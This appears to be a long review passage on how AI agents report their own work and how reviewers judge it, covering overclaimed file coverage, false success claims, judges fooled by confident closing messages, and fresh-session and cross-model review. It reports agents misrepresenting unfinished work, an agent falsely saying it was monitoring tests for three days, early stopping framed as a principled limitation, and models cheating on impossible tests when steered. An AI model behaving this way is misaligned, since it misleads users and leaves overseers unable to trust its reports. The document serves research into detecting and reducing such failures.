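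With delegation, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, because far more reviews were complete. Sonnet 5 was the only model that produced more, and the increase was slight. The percentage rose because the calculation excludes completed reviews, and delegation left a different group of incomplete ones. The rise therefore doesn't show that delegation makes agents less honest. In some of the remaining cases, a subagent may have skipped a file and told the main agent that its part was done. The main agent would then have passed on a false statement without any record of the gap in its own context. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without checking them.

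Agents missed more of the planted defects when they left files unread. Those that had touched every file missed 32%, and those that overclaimed missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. The misses came from unread lines rather than from the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their context, and 2% of the time otherwise. But an overclaim, unlike an admission, doesn't let the user know to look again.

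These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the tasks by trial and error, mainly against Claude Opus, and chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### False success and the judges who believe it

An agent can also do everything it reports and still be wrong about the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent declares a task complete although the final state of the system shows that it is not. This differs from an overclaim, which conflicts with the record of the agent's actions. For example, an agent might change the wrong booking and report, perhaps in good faith, that it has changed the booking.

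AppWorld is a test in which agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Some agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail", and a program then checks whether the apps are in the right state. Advani collected 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a result, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) it had recorded "success".

That figure is a share of failed runs only, and not all failed runs were counted. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whatever happened, and another 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. The models are also old, and the best known is GPT-4o. In a second collection, which covers newer models on a customer-service test called tau2-bench, 616 of 1,730 failures (36%) ended with a message claiming success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking,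 which tended to explain in its written reasoning why the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A company could ask another model to read each conversation and decide whether the agent had done the job. Advani tested five such judges on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones. The table shows how well each judge told the two apart, first with the whole conversation and then without the agent's last message. An AUROC of 0.5 means the judge did no better than guessing.

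| Judge | AUROC, whole conversation | AUROC, last message removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Advani attributes these poor results to the confident language of the closing message, such as a statement that a refund has gone through. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated failed runs with such a message 0.27 to 0.36 more likely to be complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some of this difference is legitimate, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. A small preliminary test measured the effect of the message more directly by replacing honest endings with confident ones in failed runs while keeping the work the same. The verdict changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

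Confident endings mislead judges, but they explain only part of the problem. Without the last message, three of the five judges did somewhat better, but none did well. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification brought no further improvement. It may be hard to tell from a transcript whether a database ended up in the right state.

The corresponding result for AppWorld, where no judge's AUROC exceeded 0.54, doesn't show that the judges were misled. Advani concludes that long sequences of actions misled them, since those agents write no closing message. But the judges had to say whether each task was complete, and all 200 runs in that test had failed, half of them false successes and half failures that the agent had admitted. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored 0.5.

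Advani recommends a much simpler program that learns from labelled examples which words tend to accompany a false success. On tau2-bench its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, clearly better than the judges. A more striking comparison is less reliable. If a company checks only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program is supposed to find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. The two figures must come from different mixtures of runs, because

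share found = share checked × precision ÷ share of false successes among all runs

where precision is the proportion of the checked runs that really are false successes. The reported precision was 50% for the program and 58% for the judge, so false successes made up about 7% of the program's runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, checking 10% of them can find at most 22%, even with perfect judgement.

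False success accounted for 3% of failures in the telephone-support tasks of tau2-bench, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and shop tasks. The simulated customer in the telephone tasks can check the state of the device, which makes a false claim easy to expose. That could explain the difference, but the tasks differ in other ways too, and the 3% is only 15 cases.

### Early stopping and cheating

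Neither study of false reports looked at the reasons an agent gives for stopping. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on pre-release tests, addresses them in a passage quoted in the essay *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness*. Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, review a draft of the alignment chapter. The review described a pattern, well known inside the company, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and "framing this as a principled limitation". It also mentioned evidence from inside the network suggesting that Opus 4.8 was aware it was taking a shortcut.

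This is weak evidence for a striking claim, because it is a model's comment on a draft, with no count of cases. Anthropic's pilot users complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping", which supports the first half of the comment. Those complaints don't show whether the model used principle as an excuse.

One transcript quoted in the essay is more informative. A user had asked Opus 4.8 to watch a set of automated tests until they passed. Over three days the agent kept reporting that it was watching, but the monitoring process had stopped. When the user asked whether it was really watching, it said no and explained that it had kept writing "running" without restarting the process. It had treated starting the process as proof that it was still running. The agent answered correctly when asked directly, so the information had been available to it all along.

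Opus 4.8 did very well on Anthropic's short tests of the same failing. When it summarised a record of coding work that contained hidden failures, it left them out only 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports the same result as 96.3% of flaws flagged. But the record was written in advance, so this was off-policy judging. Anthropic also calls these tests "toy" evaluations that predict little about long tasks. In Smyth and colleagues' study, the newer Opus 5 misreported its own coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that summarises short records honestly will also report honestly on long work.

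A different experiment changed the model's internal state directly. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, maps 171 emotion concepts to patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. According to The Decoder, the researchers derived the vector for each emotion from 1,000 generated stories. They could then strengthen or weaken an emotion by activation steering, the method Barzdukas and colleagues tried using to reduce self-preference.

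Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. *The Method Actors* (Annaswamy, 2026) describes one in which a function had to run faster than is mathematically possible. The only way to pass the tests was to cheat, for instance by writing code that satisfied the tests without doing the job. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports that steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from roughly 5% to roughly 70%, while steering it towards "calm" lowered the rate.

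Because the researchers altered the vector themselves, this is evidence that it causes the behaviour. The finding doesn't depend on the model feeling anything. It also doesn't show what the model would say about its behaviour, since a model could cheat and, if asked, correctly describe its solution as a cheat. To test whether desperation also distorts judgement, the researchers could steer the model while it reviews a fixed set of honest and dishonest solutions, and see whether steering makes it approve more of the dishonest ones.

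### Reward, misjudgement or lack of room

The most common explanation for these failures is that training rewards work that looks finished. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes frontier agents as seeking apparent success, and Smyth and colleagues take their framing from it. When a grader sees only the final report, a report that confidently presents incomplete work as finished can score higher than one that admits the gaps, and training would then reinforce the false claim.

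Smyth and colleagues also describe a case in which the grader never makes a mistake. If every training task is easy enough to complete, "do the work and report it" and "report that the work is done" earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't determine which of the two the model learns, and the difference appears only later, on a task long enough that the model may leave the work unfinished.

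Several observations fit this account. OpenAI traced false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. During training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what a grader would check, and Anthropic worried that the model might be prioritizing looking successful over succeeding. But Anthropic saw this reasoning relatively early in training and found nothing similar in the released model's text. Howe and Carroll's experiment shows that rewarding a model's answers can change its reasoning. However, nobody has yet shown that a particular reward causes overclaiming, and Smyth and colleagues say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study.

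OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that the training didn't work for long reviews, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison.

Honest misjudgement must account for some cases. Models overestimate their chance of success before they have done any work, and a model that expects to succeed will sometimes report success by mistake. In the proof review, for example, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective file. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form, apparently without noticing the difference, and then approved the proof. It also said that it had checked every step line by line and that each had a justification, although the faulty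 step had none. The model had hardly any work to avoid, so a wish to be finished seems a poor explanation.

Missing information can also produce false claims. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, asked assistants for things like a reminder the next morning. With no tool for setting reminders, four small open-weight models promised or claimed something impossible in 45.9% of their replies, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the models a few plain facts, including that they could not act after the conversation ended, cut the small models' failures nearly in half, so a large part of the problem was that they lacked this information. But when the models had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information made no difference, and they kept promising reminders without setting them.

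If agents falsely claim success because finishing the task would take a lot of effort, such claims should be more common on hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did find most cheating on its hardest tasks. But in AppWorld, the share of failures that the agent declared a success fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. Misjudgement could explain this drop, because a failure on an easy task may leave no sign that anything went wrong, while a hard task produces errors that the agent can see.

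The weakest of the three explanations is that agents fill their context or near a step limit and have to stop. The whole security audit takes up only 3.5% of the smallest context window in Smyth and colleagues' study, yet misleading reports still accounted for most of the missed defects there. Subagents, which have their own contexts, did raise the average share of lines read from 67% to 87%, so these limits, or habits learned from training on shorter tasks, may help explain why agents leave work undone. Neither can explain why agents don't mention the unfinished work, since an admission takes one sentence.

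One experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same file reviews. The first copy's grader would see only the final report, while the second's would also compare every claim in the report with the record of tool calls. Researchers would then give both copies new reviews and stop each agent after the same 60 files out of 100, so that all of them have the same amount of work to report. Just before writing, half of the agents would get an accurate list of the 40 unopened files, and the other half would get a list of the same length that gives only file sizes. In a separate test, some agents would work without interruption under a normal length limit and others under a much larger one.

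If agents overclaim because they misjudge their work, giving them the list of unopened files should nearly eliminate false claims in both copies. If the cause is reward for looking finished, the first copy should still claim complete reviews when it has the list, and the second should not. If the cause is lack of room, the larger limit should lead to complete reviews, which would make the reports true. If more than one of these results occurs, the sizes of the effects would show how much each cause contributes.

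The list could be tried now on existing models, without any training. Its one drawback is that it may also suggest to the agent that somebody is checking, so if false claims became less common, it would be unclear whether the information or the suspicion of being checked was the cause. But if the list states that the agent has not opened a file, and the agent still claims directly below it to have read that file, the agent can't have lacked the information.

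## Does a reviewer with a fresh context, or a different model, judge better?

Suppose a developer doubts an agent's report, so they open a new session with another company's model, give it the finished patch and let it run the tests. It finds a fault that the agent missed. The developer has changed three things at once, because this reviewer hasn't seen the conversation, is a different model and has tools. Opening a new session with the same model is the simplest of these changes, and it might have been enough.

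| Change | Errors it could remove | Errors it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the conversation | Leniency towards the model's own earlier turn; the pull of an answer it has already given | Mistakes the model would make again; a preference for its own style |
| Changing the model | Mistakes and preferences peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Adding tools or tests | False beliefs that evidence can contradict | Faults that nobody thinks to check for; excuses for faults already found |

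A reviewer in a new session can still be overconfident. The reviewer that gave the failed login patch a 92% chance of working was in a separate session from the agent that wrote it. Confident closing messages like those that misled Advani's judges can also mislead a reviewer in a new session if the developer pastes them in with the work. Removing the conversation can remove useful information too, since a reviewer can't notice a missing feature without knowing that the user asked for it.

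### The same model in a new session

Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at telling its working patches from its failing ones in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a new session also helps a model find specific errors in longer pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error, for example, made a program that counts working days include Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

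A review is a list of findings. Its precision is the share of those findings that match a planted error, and its recall is the share of the planted errors that it found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a review reports four findings and two of them match any of the five planted errors, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything or by reporting only its most certain finding.

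The table gives the corrected results. The precision and recall figures come from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same 30 pieces.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, told the context | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
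| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session beat a single review in the same session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. It didn't find more of the planted errors, and its lead came from fewer false alarms. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Song found a significant difference only between the new session and the second review in the same session.

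The first version of the paper made the much stronger claims that the new session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. But its significance tests used only the first run, and the scores show that the ranking changed between runs.

| F1 in each run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded |
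| New session, told the context | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded one run after an audit of the records. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm they came from a real review. Excluding this run raised the score for a single same-session review from 24.6% to 27.1% and removed most of the new session's apparent advantage.

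Even the one significant comparison depends heavily on the first run, where the gap was 18.5 points. It was 2.5 points in the second run and slightly negative in the third. The conditions also differed in ways other than the session. Song's script for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not criticised before, which could by itself have produced weaker findings. Many of the new-session reviews were in English, while the same-session ones were in Korean, and the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of the errors. Song's revised conclusion is that if someone wants a second review, a new session is better for it.

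The matching program counted a real fault as a false alarm if Song hadn't planted it, so the low scores don't mean that Claude was wrong about 70% of its findings. Claude inserted the planted errors in separate sessions, so the reviewing model had not made them itself. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a new session makes a model more likely to notice its own mistakes.

### Mistakes that survive a new session

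In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality is. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, in a new session with the author models' names withheld. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers as correct.

Jin and colleagues found that all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and about 90% of comparable errors of its own.

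As with self-preference, a model may stand by a wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake, such as seeing a shadow on the wrong side of an X-ray both times. Jin and colleagues had the models retry the questions they had got wrong without seeing their first answers. In 79% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. Hiding the first answer stops it from influencing the model but doesn't correct the misreading that produced it.

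In Khullar and colleagues' tests on code, a new session removed nearly all of the leniency. This fits the result on medical images if most of the leniency towards code came from the conversation and most of the errors on the images came from what the models could see. The models that read images were also much smaller and often could not do the task.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checks by other models on a larger scale, using 37 models and nine sets of questions. They measured how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until a verifier accepted an answer:

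gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a verifier from another model family. The gain is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's.

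Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. They may have already caught the errors they were able to catch while they were answering, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Checking solutions from other families may also look more useful partly because those families include weaker models, which make more mistakes that are probably easier to spot.

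### Does a different model find more?

In the follow-up, Song gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares these models with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the pieces, when each reviewer saw only the work.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
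| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the three other models differed significantly from Claude in F1. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors, but a larger share of its findings were false alarms. Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. A keyword search found 187 such cases among the other models' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%), mostly claims that features or tools Claude had mentioned did not exist.

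A second model seems to help more when it joins the first than when it replaces it. In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 finds more errors, rather than because it differs from Claude. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

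The best reviewer may also depend on what is being reviewed. On the programs, Claude had the highest F1, 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 had 29.8% with the same information. On the tutorials, every test with Claude scored between 17% and 25%, and every test with another model scored between 30% and 42%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Review by a different model can also make a draft worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and review their own and each other's drafts. Each reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and had to submit a final program.

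| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review improved GPT-5.5's drafts whichever model did it, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse, so using a different model as the reviewer is not enough to ensure an improvement. The simplest explanation is that Claude was much better at these programming problems, so GPT-5.5 had few errors to find in Claude's drafts and many working programs it could break. In one case it replaced a correct solution with a new design that failed. A reviewer that could only comment, or that first had to decide whether to change anything, might have broken fewer programs.

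Some of the fixes had little to do with judgement. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading GPT-5.5's answer. For anyone free to choose the writer, Claude working alone was also the better option. It passed 91.4% of the problems at 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer passed 89.7% at 44 cents.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

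Suppose a program contains 100 errors and two reviewers each miss 30 of them. How many they find together depends on how far their misses overlap. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + φ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.21φ.

| Misses | Missed by both | Found by at least one | Added by the second reviewer |
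|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 9 | 91 | 21 |
| Partly shared (φ = 0.39) | 17 | 83 | 13 |
| Identical (φ = 1) | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Both reviewers are equally good in every row. When their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 errors that the first one missed. When their misses are identical, it catches none, and its agreement with the first reviewer falsely reassures the developer. The second reviewer can also add false alarms in all three cases.

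In Song's first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their results had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found 96 between them. They had 35 in common and found 85. Part of the extra overlap arises because some errors are easy and others hard for any reader. Two sessions with the same model overlapped more. Both found 52% to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% when one session used Claude and the other used another company's model.

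The value of φ in the middle row comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

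effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Adding judges of the same kind would help little, because with a correlation between errors (φ) of 0.391, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

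*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using judges from different model families or with different prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. Errors were still less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training (0.36 to 0.39).

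These figures may not carry over to code. Whether one sentence follows from another is sometimes a matter of opinion, so the models may have been at least as right as the human majority on some of the questions that all nine got "wrong". With code, running the tests can settle a disagreement without a majority vote.

### Giving the reviewer evidence

Tools let a reviewer open the source files, repeat a calculation or run the program. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps when the model stays the same. An agent attempted each task ten times, producing reports, spreadsheets or code, and the same model then chose the attempt it judged best without seeing the correct answer. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

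| How the model chose | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (a single attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best method that only read the attempts | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| With source files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| With tools and a checking procedure | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| The same, then correcting the chosen attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Tools alone produced about half of the full procedure's improvement in choosing an attempt, and they were hardly better than careful reading. The rest came from telling the model what to check. In the full procedure, the model uses one session to investigate claims on which the ten attempts disagree, and another to look for evidence against the claims they all share and for requirements they all missed. It then weighs both sets of findings in a new session. Combining the two investigations in one session lowered Claude's final average by 0.8 points, so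 separate contexts helped a little here too.

The attempts needed checking even where they agreed. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's attempts shared were wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a revenue figure that every attempt reports in dollars although the source is in euros. Their procedure still missed many shared errors. In about 70% of these misses, the model had checked a correct earlier result, and the mistake came in a later step.

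Jin and colleagues had some success with a more specific check on medical images. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they identified the smallest visible detail that would decide between them and had a new session look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The check worked better than simply answering again, but it can still overturn more right answers than wrong ones when most of the accepted answers are right.

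A reviewer also needs enough surrounding material to understand the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI reviews all of its internal code changes with the same Codex model that writes code. The reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines. This is compatible with removing the conversation, because the rest of the code can show that a change breaks something elsewhere, while the author's explanation may only repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake.

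### Anthropic's separate evaluator

Companies usually combine these changes, and Anthropic described one example in detail in March 2026. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead there according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, was trying to have Claude build whole applications without human help. Agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show whether a design is good.

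Rajasekaran divided the job among three agents. A planner turned a short request into a detailed specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and reported faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, which numbered 27 in one stage. If the result fell below a fixed standard on any of four measures, such as functionality, the generator had to try again.

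The separate evaluator was still lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were not a big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. In Rajasekaran's experience, making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

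Rajasekaran compared the arrangement with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* lists the times and costs.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The game did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with some faults |

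The better result can't be credited to the evaluator alone, because the three agents also had 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much, and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features. For the same $200, a single agent could have made 22 attempts, and one of them might have worked. The comparison is useful engineering experience, and the evaluator did catch real faults, according to its logs. But it wasn't a controlled trial, since Rajasekaran compared only one run of each setup and judged the results personally.

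The account also shows that a remedy can become unnecessary with the next model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it judged to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation did not stop this, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context completely and gave a new agent written notes on the state of the work and the next steps. Unlike a reviewer, the new agent continues the work and relies on its predecessor's notes, including any mistakes in them. The habit had largely gone in Opus 4.5, the next model Rajasekaran used, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight".

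The evaluator became somewhat less useful in the same way. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a four-hour, $124 run to build a browser-based music studio, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything.

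Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the system by removing a lot at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time made this clearer. A developer could use the same method to find out whether a reviewer's new session, different model or tools are still worth keeping.

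## Does instructing a reviewer to look for faults make it more accurate?

Rajasekaran made Anthropic's separate evaluator usable partly by rewriting its instructions until it stopped dismissing the problems it found. This remedy is easy to apply because it needs no second model or new tools. A developer can replace "Is this patch correct?" with "What is wrong with this patch?" An instruction to search for faults before giving a verdict is called an adversarial prompt.

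Telling a reviewer to look for faults could make it examine a patch more closely and find faults it would have missed. It could also make the reviewer object more readily to any patch, whether or not it has faults. Either change reduces overconfidence, but only closer examination helps a developer decide which patches to accept.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. The same models estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt, in separate sessions and without running any code.

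Each model gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, then reviewed the finished patch under two sets of instructions. One asked it to estimate the chance that the patch was correct. The other told it that its job was to find problems, such as unhandled cases and gaps, and then asked for an estimate. The table gives the average estimates, to within a point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
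|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review with an adversarial prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All but one of the estimates were too high. The adversarial prompt lowered the average by 12 to 15 points, but the average was still at least 20 points above the actual success rate.

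Seeing the finished patch seems to have helped the models surprisingly little in telling successes from failures. The AUROC was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, and GPT's 95% interval before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

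The estimates fell during the work, but the drops were mostly uninformative. Claude's estimate fell in 97% of its attempts and GPT's in 71%, by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. Claude's even fell slightly further in its successes (46 points) than in its failures (38 points). Stopping an agent when its estimate fell would therefore have stopped good attempts along with bad ones. The estimates may have fallen because a half-finished change looks incomplete. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

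In contrast to this decline, the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they worked. Those models gave repeated estimates in the same conversation as the work, whereas the models here read the record in a separate session. The difference is consistent with the idea that earlier estimates in the context keep later ones high, but the models and tasks also differed.

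Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Kaddour and colleagues call this self-preference and report the opposite for Gemini, which gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. But both judges simply rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did succeed more often. Wu's calculation, which cancels out each judge's leniency and each author's quality, leaves a preference for their own work of only 2 points:

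½(74 + 72) − ½(51 + 91) = 2

### Lower estimates or better ones?

A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, is a best-case example of how an adversarial prompt can help. The patch was meant to include a certain identifier in search results, and it did this by adding the identifier to the list of fields that the program requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the program handled similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of succeeding. The reviewer with the adversarial prompt traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier from the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

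One well-chosen example can't show whether the prompt usually leads to such discoveries. To find out, Kaddour and colleagues separately measured how much the prompt lowered the estimates for working patches and for failing ones. Only a larger drop for failing patches would suggest that the reviewer is finding real faults.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary → adversarial | Calibration error, ordinary → adversarial |
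|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.37 → 0.24 |

The prompt made GPT harsher but no better at distinguishing patches that worked from patches that didn't. Its estimates fell by the same amount for both, and its AUROC did not improve. Calibration error alone does not reveal this, because it improved by a similar amount for all three models.

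A developer can correct uniform overconfidence without a new prompt. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses past results to fit a curve that converts each stated estimate into a more realistic probability. It reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. The 0.01 figure is probably too optimistic, because on 100 new tasks chance alone would usually move the success rate by several points. Platt scaling doesn't change which patches rank highest, but if a prompt only lowers the estimates, scaling can lower them more accurately.

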